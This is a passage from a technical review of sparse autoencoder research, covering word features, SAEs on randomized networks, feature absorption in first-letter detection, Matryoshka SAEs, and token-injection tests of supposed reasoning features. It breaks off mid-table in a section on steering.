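Most of the first 25 features of the tokenized TopK SAE are "complex" only in comparison with single-token features. They respond to short patterns, such as "shown that" and "found that", a number followed by "feet" or "degrees", or "in the" followed by any token. Dooms and Wilhelm classify only one of the 25, for film plots, as following an overall theme. Another responds only if the current token has occurred earlier in the text. Many short patterns would follow from the imbalance argument, because the table covers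 only single tokens and leaves common pairs as frequent as before.

The trained table also provides good evidence that the model's activations retain the token's identity. Dooms and Wilhelm searched for the table vector closest to the activation at the end of a text, which identified the last token 98% of the time in layer 5 and 88% in layer 10. Word features at these depths therefore correspond to information that is present in the activations. The training text helps explain why so many of the dictionary's features represent that information.

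### SAEs on untrained networks

The model may not have had to learn to retain each token's identity. An untrained network also assigns each token its own vector, and the residual stream carries that vector from layer to layer. SAEs trained on such a network should therefore find word features too.

Heap and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on three kinds of randomized copy:

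- the model's weights before any training;
- random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones in each matrix;
- the same random weights, but with the trained embeddings left in place.

The negative control was the trained model with a new random vector in place of the embedding at every token. The word "bank", for example, then has a different vector each time it occurs, which removes the consistency that a word feature depends on.

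To measure how widely a feature's activation spreads over the vocabulary, they took the texts on which it is most active and added up its scores for each vocabulary item. If $p_i$ is item $i$'s share of the total, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

With logarithms to base 2, an even spread over four items gives 2, and over eight items gives 3.

Entropy didn't rise with depth in the randomized models as it did in the trained ones. It was also usually lower, so features of the randomized models kept responding to one or a few tokens even in late layers. Entropy was consistently high in the negative control. A feature that responds to an arbitrary assortment of words also has high entropy, so a wide vocabulary isn't necessarily a sign of abstraction.

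The measure covers only the texts where a feature is most active. The feature's weaker activations could include many other tokens, as with Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature.

### Similar interpretability scores, different features

For the same SAEs, Heap and colleagues used a language model to label 100 randomly chosen features per layer and scored the labels by fuzzing. In the largest Pythia model, scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the negative control was near chance. In small models such as Pythia-70M, the randomized versions scored lower, so the scores sometimes reflect training.

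Word features probably explain most of the overlap, because they are easy to label. Their labels can describe something much broader than a single word. For example, the label for one feature in layer 20 of a fully randomized model describes people or entities that possess or have authority over something. The feature's top three examples are "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", and the active token in all of them is "Stark".

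Labels for the trained model's features can also be too broad. One layer 8 feature is labeled as covering economic concepts, growth and business, but its three top examples all contain "Economic Development", with the activation on "Development" (and once also on "Authority"). Three examples can't rule out the broader label, but a label for just that two-word phrase would fit them at least as well.

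The average score hides a difference between the trained and randomized models. In the randomized versions of the largest model, features with higher entropy, meaning those that responded to a wider range of words, generally had worse labels. The trained model had some high-entropy features whose labels still predicted where they activated. These features are much better evidence of something learned than a high average score.

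Bricken and colleagues ran a similar control in 2023 by shuffling the weights of a one-layer model. The median automated score was higher for the shuffled model, which had more single-token features. The trained model scored higher when these features were excluded, and it also did better in human ratings. Heap and colleagues describe the automated scores as having separated the trained and random models in that experiment, but the two studies' findings are closer than that description implies.

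It is less clear why random networks produce activations that suit an SAE so well. They may preserve sparse structure already present in the input. If an input is $x = Dz$, where $z$ has few non-zero entries, multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which changes the directions but keeps the same sparse scores $z$. Random networks may also create some of this structure, since a small random MLP made even Gaussian inputs easier to reconstruct sparsely in an experiment by Heap and colleagues. Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more in language models.

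### SAEs with random parts

Instead of randomizing the model, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept it trained and randomized parts of the SAE. They used three baselines:

- Frozen Decoder has random decoder vectors that never change, while the encoder trains normally.
- Soft-Frozen Decoder lets each decoder vector move, but only within a cosine of 0.8 of its random starting point.
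- Frozen Encoder has random encoder rows, so training can adjust only the thresholds and the decoder.

The results below are for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features and an average of 160 active per token. The second column is the share of variance in the activations that the SAE reconstructs. The probing columns give sparse probing accuracy with one or five features. Causal editing tests whether changing features can alter one fact without disturbing others.

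| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, 1 feature | Probing, 5 features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs. Their headline figures use the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline comes close to the fully trained SAE on every measure. Across models, layers and SAE types, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on single-feature probing and causal editing, and it explained more variance in all 30 comparisons. The gaps are still surprisingly small for SAEs with random parts, and a high score on one of these tests is weak evidence that an SAE found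 the model's own directions.

Korznikov and colleagues measured interpretability by labelling 200 features with a language model and scoring the labels by detection, with 100 texts per feature. The average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained BatchTopK SAE and 0.88 for the Soft-Frozen Decoder. Chanin estimates that two such scores must differ by about 0.016 to be reliably different, so this small gap may be real.

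This near-tie is weak evidence about whether the activation patterns required training. A label describes when a feature is active, which depends on the encoder, and the soft-frozen SAE has a fully trained encoder. Its decoder is also less random than the name suggests, because training can still change it substantially. A vector of length one with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 in any direction at a right angle to that starting point.

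Frozen Encoder is the more relevant baseline for traces, because its random rows largely determine where each feature is active. It did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. With 160 of 73,728 features active per token, the average feature is active on about 0.2% of tokens. Some features may have scored well because those tokens, the furthest along a random direction, include many occurrences of the same word or similar words. Readable patterns can arise without a learned encoder, but training the encoder makes them far more common.

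### A test with known directions

Korznikov and colleagues also tested the effect of frequency directly. They trained four types of SAE on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were far more common than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but nearly all the directions they recovered were among the most common. TopK recovered 43% of the directions, and the other three types recovered 7% to 9%.

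This fits the imbalance argument, but unequal frequencies explain only part of the failure. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so unequal frequencies account for its drop to 43%. The other three recovered almost none even with equal frequencies. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a close match. An SAE can evidently rebuild activations fairly well with the wrong directions even when all directions are equally common.

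### What a readable token feature proves

If a feature is reliably active on "Stark", the activations at that layer distinguish "Stark" from most other tokens. This doesn't prove that training produced the distinction, because the randomized Pythia model has such a feature in layer 20. It also doesn't prove that the model uses the distinction. Proving that requires an intervention such as ablation.

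A feature is evidence of learning only if the token's identity can't explain its activation. The features for "the" in different kinds of writing are better candidates, because their scores change while the token stays the same. An untrained network is still a useful control for these features, since its attention layers also mix in earlier tokens. In Bricken and colleagues' shuffled model, some features were active on parts of recognizable contexts such as code, although nobody could find a sensible interpretation for them.

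One way to check is to train the same kind of SAE on a randomized copy of the model and look for features with the same traces. If the copy has a feature for "the" that separates machine learning text from algebra text equally well, the separation probably comes from the surrounding words and the network's architecture. Otherwise, the trained weights are a much more likely source.

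## First-letter features that miss some words

An inactive feature is harder to interpret than an active one because the model may lack the information at that token, or the SAE may have stored it in a different feature. To distinguish these cases, researchers need a property whose value they know for every token, such as a word's first letter.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, used this property to compare SAE features with probes. They found that features that seem to detect a first letter don't activate on some words starting with that letter, for no obvious reason, even though a probe can identify the letter from the same activations.

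### Comparing features with probes

Identifying a word's first letter is harder for a language model than for a human reader because the model receives a word like "short" as a single token, without its letters, and has to learn the spelling from text. Gemma 2 2B names first letters well, even for long tokens, but it gets worse at spelling whole words as they get longer.

Chanin and colleagues gave the model a few words with their first letters, then a new word such as "dog", for which it should predict "D". They trained one probe per letter on the activations at the new word, using 80% of the words for training and the rest for testing. For each letter, they chose the Gemma Scope feature whose encoder row had the highest cosine similarity with the probe. One or two features usually stood out, and choosing features by how well they classify words gave nearly the same results. A poor choice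 of feature is therefore unlikely to explain the missed words.

Precision and recall measure how well a feature detects a first letter. Precision is the share of the feature's active tokens that start with the letter, and recall is the share of words starting with the letter on which the feature is active. Suppose a feature is active on 76 of the 100 words that start with S and on 4 other words. Its precision is 76/80, or 95%, and its recall is 76%. The F1 score combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$, which gives 0.84 here.

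None of the SAEs matched the probes. SAEs with few active features per token tended to have letter features with high precision and low recall, while those with many had the reverse. Average F1 was highest with about 25 to 50 active features per token in layers 0 to 12, and 50 to 100 in later layers. The best setting also differed between letters, and rare letters such as Z did best in the sparsest SAEs.

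This pattern isn't surprising, since raising a detector's threshold tends to improve precision and lower recall. Unlike the SAEs, the probes also learned from labelled examples. The more interesting question is why a feature misses particular words.

### The missing S in "short"

Feature 6510, in a layer 3 SAE with about 16,000 features, detects words that start with S with an F1 of 0.81. In a prompt with several S words, it was active on all of them except "short". The probe still detected the S in "short", and the model could name the letter.

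Feature 1085 was active on "short" instead. It responds to variants of that one word, such as "SHORT", so it looks like an ordinary single-token feature, but its decoder vector also has a cosine of 0.12 with the S probe. That is about a fifth of the cosine for feature 6510. Feature 1085's scores are about five times as high, though, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction.

To check whether the model uses this contribution, Chanin and colleagues ablated features at "short" and measured the logit of "S" minus the average logit of the other 25 letters. Ablating feature 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, and ablating any other feature changed it by well under 0.5. When they removed the S direction from feature 1085's decoder vector and repeated the test, the effect disappeared.

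This is strong evidence that the model had the S information at "short" and used it. The gap in feature 6510's trace comes from how the SAE divided up the activation. Chanin and colleagues use the term feature absorption for cases where a specific feature takes over the direction of a more general one, and the general feature stays inactive where the specific one is active. The top examples for feature 6510 can't show this problem because they only include words on which it is active.

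Absorption may also explain an uneven result when researchers tried to change the letter that the model predicted. They set the original letter's feature to zero and raised a new letter's feature to its usual level. With the best SAEs in layers 7 to 9, this often worked, but the prediction changed completely for some words and not at all for others. If a word's own feature still supplies the old letter, setting the general letter feature to zero would have little effect.

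### Why training favours the gap

Suppose an activation has two entries, one for "starts with S" and one for "is the word short". The activation at "snake" is (1, 0), ignoring anything specific to snakes, and the activation at "short" is (1, 1). An SAE with two features could have the decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both features would be active at "short". The second decoder vector could instead be (1, 1), which reconstructs "short" by itself, with (1, −1) as the S feature's encoder row. The S feature then scores 1 at "snake" but 1 − 1 = 0 at "short".

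There are also solutions in between. If the "short" feature takes over a fraction $\delta$ of the S direction, its decoder vector is $(\delta, 1)$ and the S feature's encoder row is $(1, -\delta)$. At "short", this gives:

| Absorption | S feature's score | "Short" feature's score | Active features | Sum of scores | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None ($\delta$ = 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
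| Half ($\delta$ = 0.5) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Full ($\delta$ = 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All three solutions rebuild the activation perfectly, so the reconstruction loss does not favour the one that is easiest to interpret. Sparsity favours full absorption. If "short" makes up a share $p$ of tokens and other S words a share $q$, the average sum of the two scores is $p(2-\delta) + q$, which falls as $\delta$ rises. Many SAEs require decoder vectors of length one, in which case the fully absorbed "short" feature would need a score of about 1.41, still less than 2. A TopK SAE does not penalise scores, but absorption frees one of its $k$ places for a feature that can reduce the error elsewhere.

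Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial activations made from four known directions. An SAE with four features recovered all four directions when they occurred independently, but it learned the absorbed solution when one direction occurred only together with another. When the strength of the general direction also varied, absorption was sometimes partial. With both directions at full strength, the general feature's score dropped from 1 to 0.22, and it reached zero when the general direction was at 0.75. A trace can therefore have a dip instead of a complete gap, and a threshold could turn the dip into a gap.

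The same test would be worth running on ICA, which has no penalty for each active component. One candidate is the component that Liu and Han labelled as responding to the letter Z.

### How common absorption is

Chanin and colleagues measure the absorption rate for a letter as follows:

1. Find the feature, or small group of features, that best detects the letter.
2. Collect the words on which all of these features are inactive but the probe correctly detects the letter.
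3. Estimate the effect of ablating each active feature on the model's prediction of the letter.
4. Count the word as absorbed if the feature with the largest effect leads the next by at least 1.0 and has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe.
5. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly as starting with the letter.

Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including ones they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. In Gemma 2 2B, the rate was higher for wider and sparser SAEs but had no obvious trend across layers. They measured absorption only up to layer 17. After that, attention has moved the information about the letter to the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, so ablating a feature at the word itself has little effect.

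The rate probably underestimates absorption, since it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several features share the letter direction. But not every missed word is due to absorption. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) also found more absorption in wider and sparser SAEs, except in ReLU SAEs with fewer than about 50 active features per token. Those SAEs had failed to learn a feature for the letter, so their best letter features were active on only 9% to 70% of the words for their letter, and no other feature absorbed the rest.

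An inactive letter feature therefore has at least three possible explanations:

| Explanation | Does a probe detect the letter? | Does another feature supply the letter's direction? |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption | Yes | Yes |
| The SAE leaves the letter out | Yes | No |
| The activation lacks the letter | No | No |

Only the last of these three cases is a fact about the model, and the feature's trace looks the same in all three. A feature used to monitor for deceptive behaviour, for example, could therefore look reliable on every example where it is active and still miss cases that the model represents well.

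### How absorption differs from splitting

Researchers already knew that larger dictionaries divide general features into more specific ones, a process Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting. Their smallest dictionary, with 512 features, had one feature for "the" in mathematical writing in general, which promoted words such as "denominator" and "theorem". Their larger dictionaries had separate features for "the" in machine learning and in abstract algebra.

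Bricken and colleagues also found a feature that seemed to detect base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols, but puzzlingly missed some base64 strings. The gap made sense once they found two other base64 features. The smallest dictionary had a single feature that was active on all base64 strings. In a dictionary with 4,096 features, three features divided these strings up. One preferred letters, another digits, and the third strings that encode ordinary text. Together, the three covered roughly what the single feature had covered.

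Splitting is fairly harmless when the parts follow a rule that people can recognize. In layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found one feature that responds to tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another that responds to those starting with a capital "L". A probe that used both had an F1 about 0.08 higher than a probe that used only one, which is above the 0.03 threshold they use to identify a split. Each further feature added less than 0.01. Absorption is harder to spot because a feature for one word, such as "short", barely improves the detection of S words overall.

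Absorption also raises doubts about whether feature splitting reveals the basic units of a model. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would find a set of true features, which smaller dictionaries merge into less specific ones. But in the four-direction experiment, the SAE learned a decoder vector that combined two true directions, even though it had exactly as many features as there were true directions. A specific feature in a large dictionary may therefore be a combination that lets the SAE use one fewer active feature.

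### What Matryoshka SAEs change

Matryoshka SAEs penalize gaps in a general feature's activations, because the first features must reconstruct the input without the rest of the dictionary. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained one with 65,536 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors from the first 2,048 features, the first 6,144, and so on up to the full dictionary.

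Suppose the first group contains the S feature but not the "short" feature. If the S feature is active at "short", this group reconstructs (1, 1) as (1, 0), with a squared error of 1. If the S feature is inactive, the group outputs (0, 0), and the error is 2. The full dictionary could correct either error, but the loss still includes the first group's error.

With an average of 40 active features per token, the results were:

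| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Average number of features per letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

This is a large improvement for a small loss in reconstruction, although training took about 50% longer. The rates come from *SAEBench*, where Karvonen and colleagues extended the measure to include partial absorption and absorption by several features, so these rates aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. They also found that absorption got worse in every other type of SAE as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, but only slightly worse in Matryoshka SAEs.

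Matryoshka SAEs can also prevent gaps in features unrelated to spelling. In a small model trained on children's stories, Bussmann and colleagues found a feature for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily" in an SAE with 300 features. In an SAE with 1,000 features, the equivalent feature was inactive on "Lily", which had its own feature. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features had both a "Lily" feature and a general feature for female names that still activated on "Lily".

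The small first groups have a different problem. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an SAE with too few features mixes related directions together. If "short" made up a fifth of S words and had no feature of its own, changing the S feature's decoder vector from (1, 0) to (1, 0.25) would lower the average squared error on S words from 0.20 to about 0.16, assuming the feature's score stays at 1. In the paper's experiment with these proportions, both the encoder row and the decoder vector contained the specific direction about a quarter as strongly as the general one. This mixing, called hedging, should make the S feature's score about 25% higher at "short" than at other S words, whereas absorption would leave a gap in the trace there.

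The two errors have opposite signs, so *Feature Hedging* proposes giving the smaller groups less weight to make the errors partly cancel. In an artificial example with one general and three specific directions, a weight of 0.25 recovered the directions almost perfectly. On Gemma 2 2B, giving each group 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one improved sparse probing and reduced splitting compared with both standard and ordinary Matryoshka SAEs, while absorption stayed low. A single set of weights can't always cancel both errors for every feature.

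### Absorption beyond spelling

Some newer work uses the word "absorption" for nearly the opposite effect. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use it for a dictionary that keeps only a general direction, such as "fruit", and loses the specific ones for apples and pears. In their mathematical model, each specific direction is the general direction plus a distinct part of length $\alpha$. If $k$ specific concepts are present at once and each active feature costs $\lambda$, keeping only the general direction is cheaper when

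$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With two concepts present and $\alpha = 1$, two specific features add $2\lambda$ to the loss, while the general feature adds $\lambda$ plus a squared error of 2, so the general feature gives a lower loss once $\lambda$ exceeds 2. With only one concept present, it never gives a lower loss, because it adds an error without reducing the number of active features. The first-letter test has only one concept present, since each token is a single word. The specific features in this model also contain the general direction, just as the "short" feature contains the S direction. The formula therefore doesn't explain why S features miss words, and a Matryoshka SAE's low absorption rate on first letters is weak evidence of whether it keeps specific concepts.

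First letters remain the usual test of absorption. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses them and counts a feature as representing a letter only if its F1 is above 0.4. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds families of concepts, which is useful because spelling is unusually strict: "short" always starts with S, whereas "check" only sometimes refers to banking. When Chanin and colleagues loosened the link in their artificial data, so that the specific direction occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general feature's score where both directions were present fell to 0.67 instead of zero. A topic feature may therefore be more likely to weaken than to switch off at words that have their own features.

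## Supposed reasoning features tested by inserting tokens

Researchers can check exactly which words a feature for words starting with S misses, because every token has a known first letter, but they have no such labels for reasoning. Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer (a chain of thought), and this text often contains words such as "wait", "so" and "alternatively". A feature that is active on chains of thought may therefore respond to the reasoning or only to these words.

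Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, looked for reasoning features in the DeepSeek-R1 model built on Llama 8B. They chose ten words that appear much more often in DeepSeek-R1's output than in reference solutions to the same problems, and ranked SAE features by their activity from two tokens before each of these words to three tokens after. They judged that 46 of the top 200 features tracked uncertainty, exploration or reflection. The method in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) also relies on words. Its first step keeps only the features that make keywords for a reasoning strategy more likely. Chen, Plaat and van Stein, in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, instead compared Pythia models working on mathematics problems with and without a chain of thought.

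Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tried to disprove the claim that such features represent reasoning. They inserted the tokens most associated with a feature into ordinary text to see whether the feature became active. For the features that stayed inactive, they used a language model to search for counterexamples to the claim.

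### How a feature becomes a candidate

Ma and colleagues took 1,000 reasoning texts and 1,000 ordinary texts and cut each to 64 tokens. The reasoning came either from s1K-1.1, a set of hard mathematics problems with chains of thought, or from General Inquiry, a set of more varied questions. The ordinary texts came from the Pile. For each text $x$, they recorded feature $i$'s highest score at any token:

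$$a_i(x) = \max_t f_i(x, t)$$

They compared the two groups of maxima with Cohen's $d$, which is the difference between the averages divided by the pooled standard deviation:

$$d_i = \frac{\bar{a}_i^{\,R} - \bar{a}_i^{\,N}}{s_i}$$

Here $R$ stands for reasoning and $N$ for ordinary text. If a feature's maximum averages 6 on reasoning text and 2 on ordinary text, with a standard deviation of 5, then $d$ is 0.8. The candidates were the 100 features with the highest $d$. The 14 main configurations pair each of seven layers with each of the two reasoning datasets. Three of the layers are from Gemma 3 4B, three are from Gemma 3 12B, and one is from the DeepSeek model.

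Taking a feature's maximum score in each text ignores how many tokens it is active on, which favours features that spike. Suppose a feature scores 3 at all 64 tokens of every reasoning text but also scores 3 at one stray token in every ordinary text. Its average score is 3 on reasoning text and about 0.05 on ordinary text, but its maximum is 3 on both, so it would not become a candidate. A feature that is active only on an opening "Okay" would easily qualify. Ranking by the average score as well would have caught features that stay active throughout reasoning text.

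The texts are also limited by their length of 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words. Many of the published examples contain little more than a restatement of the problem and a plan for solving it, so they have few places where a feature for noticing a mistake could activate.

### Which layers depend least on particular tokens

Ma and colleagues concentrated on middle-to-late layers, where they thought reasoning features were most likely to be. To support this choice, they computed a token concentration ratio for each feature, which is the share of its total activation that falls on the 30 tokens that activate it most. This ratio is a looser version of the top item's share.

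In Gemma 3 12B, the average ratio was lower in the middle layers than in early or late ones, and the entropy of the activation across tokens was higher. The other models followed a similar pattern. Heap and colleagues, however, had found that entropy rises with depth in trained Pythia models. Ma and colleagues attribute the increase in concentration near the output to late layers specializing in predicting the next token.

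Even in the chosen layers, most candidates in the January 2026 preprint (51% to 83%, depending on the configuration) had more than half of their activation on 30 different tokens. Some of this is probably due to the small sample, a thousand texts of at most 64 tokens each. A feature that is active on only 25 different tokens in that sample has a ratio of 100% whatever it represents.

### Why an SAE might keep the cue

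The paper also gives a mathematical reason to expect SAEs to favour words like "wait". In Ma and colleagues' model, an activation on reasoning text has two parts. One is a stable cue that points in the same direction each time. The other is variation spread over $k-1$ further dimensions, because the content of the reasoning differs from text to text. With a cue of strength $a$ and variation of total strength $b$, this amounts to

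$$x = a\, e_1 + \frac{b}{\sqrt{k-1}} \sum_{j=2}^{k} g_j\, e_j$$

where the directions $e_j$ are at right angles and each $g_j$ follows a bell curve with variance one. The average squared length of the second part, its energy, is $b^2$ however many dimensions share it.

Now let an SAE with one feature per direction minimize the squared reconstruction error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute scores. The best solution moves each score towards zero by $\lambda/2$ and removes any score smaller than that. The cue loses only this fixed amount. The variation can lose nearly everything, because it is thin in each dimension. What matters is the ratio of the threshold to its typical size in one dimension:

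$$u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

The theorem states that the share of the variation's energy that survives is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}$$

With a penalty of $\lambda = 0.4$ and $b = 1$, the threshold is 0.2:

| Dimensions sharing the variation | Typical size in each | $u$ | Upper bound on surviving energy | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.2 | 1 | 48% | 15% |
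| 100 | 0.1 | 2 | 5% | 1% |

The last column uses the exact expression behind the bound, $2[(1+u^2)\Phi(-u) - u\varphi(u)]$, where $\varphi$ is the bell curve's density and $\Phi(-u)$ is the area below $-u$. The suppression is therefore considerably stronger than the bound implies. A cue with a strength of 1 has the same energy as the variation but drops only to 0.8, so it keeps 64% of its energy in both rows.

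This shows how a sparsity penalty could make an SAE lose reasoning, but only if reasoning takes this form. If the variation instead went entirely into one of the 25 dimensions at a time, a different one for each kind of inference, every kind would have a strength of 1 when present, and its feature would keep 64% of the energy, just like the cue. The model assumes this doesn't happen. It also leaves out the learned dictionary and the encoder. The dictionary has many more features than dimensions and can give common combinations their own directions, and the encoder may not find the best scores.

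The result also depends on how the SAE enforces sparsity. Galichin and colleagues trained the DeepSeek SAE with an L1 penalty, but the Gemma SAEs use JumpReLU, which doesn't shrink the scores that pass the threshold. With the same threshold of 0.2, JumpReLU would preserve about 80% of the variation's energy with 25 dimensions and 26% with 100. Ma and colleagues also analyse a TopK version, in which a strong cue can take one of the limited places ahead of many weak directions.

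### Inserting a feature's favourite tokens

The injection test checks whether tokens alone can activate a candidate:

1. Rank the tokens in the reasoning texts by the feature's average score on them, and do the same for sequences of two and three tokens.
2. Take 500 ordinary texts as a baseline.
3. Insert some of the top-ranked tokens or sequences into 500 ordinary texts.
4. Compare the feature's maxima on the two groups with Cohen's $d$.
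5. Repeat this with eight ways of inserting tokens, and classify the feature by the largest effect.

One of the eight methods puts three tokens at the start of the text, another scatters them through it, and a third replaces existing words with them. Others insert longer sequences, sometimes with the tokens that usually come before them.

The four classes are easier to interpret with a translation of $d$. The last column gives the chance that a random text with inserted tokens has a higher maximum than a random baseline text, assuming that both groups follow bell curves of equal width:

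| Class | Cohen's $d$ | Required p-value | Chance of a higher maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | At least 0.8 | Below 0.01 | At least 71% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | Below 0.01 | 64% to 71% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | Below 0.05 | 56% to 64% |
| Context-dependent | Below 0.2, or not significant | | Below 56%, or uncertain |

Ma and colleagues' headline figure is that 45% to 90% of candidates respond to injection across 22 configurations. It counts all of the first three classes, including features for which the inserted tokens barely beat a coin toss. The share with a large effect is much lower:

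| Configurations | Any response | Large effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 and DeepSeek, 14 main configurations | 45% to 90% | 23% to 66% (about 44% overall) |
| Gemma 2 9B, mathematics | 46% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, general questions | 43% | 6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, mathematics | 56% | 2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, general questions | 43% | 1% |

The 45% to 90% range covers only the main configurations, and Gemma 2 falls slightly below it. Two other ways of ranking the candidates, tried on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, gave 95% and 96%.

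The Gemma 2 results are hard to reconcile with a general claim that tokens drive these features. Ma and colleagues report that the features depend less on tokens in Gemma 2 but don't explain why. The models, SAEs and candidate features all differ from those for Gemma 3, so there are several possible causes.

### What a response to injection means

Judging each feature by the strongest of eight insertions produces few false positives by chance. With 500 texts in each group, the standard error of $d$ is about 0.06, so a feature that didn't respond to any insertion would reach 0.2 on at least one of the eight less than 1% of the time. But this rule sets a very low standard for calling a feature token-driven, because one effective insertion is enough even if the other seven do nothing.

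The baseline is a bigger concern, because Ma and colleagues compare texts that contain inserted tokens with untouched texts, not with texts that contain randomly chosen tokens. Any disturbance from inserting three unrelated words into a passage therefore counts as a response to those particular words. In the configuration they examined most closely, layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B on mathematics, adding tokens at the start was the most effective method for 69.7% of the features. This also changes the start of the text, where language models' activations are often unusual. A control with random tokens in the same places would separate the effects of insertion from responses to the particular words.

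A feature's response to injected tokens also doesn't mean that those tokens explain its activity on reasoning text. Suppose a feature's maximum activation averages 1 on ordinary text, 2 on ordinary text with injected tokens and 8 on reasoning text, with a standard deviation of 2. The injection effect is $d = 0.5$, so the feature counts as partially token-driven, although the tokens reproduce only a seventh of the difference between ordinary text and reasoning text.

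Ma and colleagues provide the numbers for such a comparison in that same configuration:

| Text | Average activation | Median activation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 416.5 | 26.2 |
| Ordinary with inserted tokens | 549.8 | 68.5 |
| Reasoning | 558.3 | 144.2 |

Injection reproduces 94% of the difference when measured by averages, but only 36% when measured by medians. Ma and colleagues conclude from the averages that injection brings activation to the same level as in reasoning text. A few features with very large scores dominate the averages, so the medians are probably a better guide to a typical candidate feature.

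The feature rankings are simpler evidence that many of the candidates don't detect reasoning in general. A feature that did should rank highly for both mathematics and general questions, but in the Gemma 3 models only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features for mathematics were also in the top 100 for general questions. The cut-off exaggerates the difference somewhat, since a feature ranked 101st counts as absent.

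### The search for counterexamples

In each configuration, up to 20 features classed as context-dependent went through a second test. For each one, Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, received the top tokens and the reasoning texts that activated the feature most, with the score at every token. It then proposed a pattern that the feature might be detecting and wrote two kinds of counterexample: ordinary text that contains the pattern and reasoning text that avoids it.

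Ma and colleagues ran each text through the model under study. An ordinary text counted as a false positive if the feature's maximum on it exceeded half the feature's highest score on any reasoning text. A reasoning text counted as a false negative if the maximum stayed below a tenth of that threshold. For a feature with a highest score of 200, these limits are 100 and 10. The search ran for up to ten rounds, stopping early if it found three valid examples of each kind. Gemini then wrote a final interpretation and classified the feature.

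None of the 248 features analysed in the main configurations qualified as a reasoning feature, and neither did any of another 80 from Gemma 2. For example, one feature in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B responds to "I" in the phrase "First, I need to". Its activation was about 677 both when the phrase introduced a plan for solving a problem and when it introduced wiping a table. The feature was nearly inactive on a paraphrase that calculated Olivia's total by adding the 2 marbles she found to the 7 she already had.

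Others depend on a questionable idea of what reasoning is. Ma and colleagues include deliberative planning in their definition, yet one of their "non-reasoning" texts describes working out whether a car's tyres have enough air by finding the recommended pressure and comparing the tyres, which is practical planning by most standards. Some paraphrases leave out reasoning that was in the original. In the original text about Jane's stickers, the writer works out that the problem calls for subtraction. The paraphrase only states which number to subtract, so a feature for choosing an operation could correctly be inactive on it. Other paraphrases keep the deliberation. One still explains why subtracting 27 from 100 requires borrowing, but the feature being tested did not activate on it.

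The standard for a genuine reasoning feature is also strict. The feature must activate reliably on reasoning across different subjects, stay inactive on ordinary text that uses the same phrases, and remain stable when someone rewrites the reasoning in another style. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature was inactive on the prefix "al-", so even a widely accepted feature might fail a determined search for exceptions. Running the same procedure on features for a script or a topic would show how many accepted features fail it. Without that comparison, zero out of 248 is good evidence that these features aren't clean detectors of reasoning, but weaker evidence that reasoning features are worse than other SAE features.

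The order of the tests also makes the standard stricter, because a feature that responded weakly to "therefore" never reached the second test, even if it responded far more strongly to arguments without the word.

### Steering towards reasoning

Ma and colleagues also tested whether strengthening a candidate feature improves the model's answers. For each of the top three features from layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, they multiplied the decoder vector by twice the feature's highest score on reasoning text and added the result to the residual stream. They evaluated the model on AIME 2024 (30 competition mathematics problems) and GPQA Diamond (difficult multiple-choice science questions).

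| Feature | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
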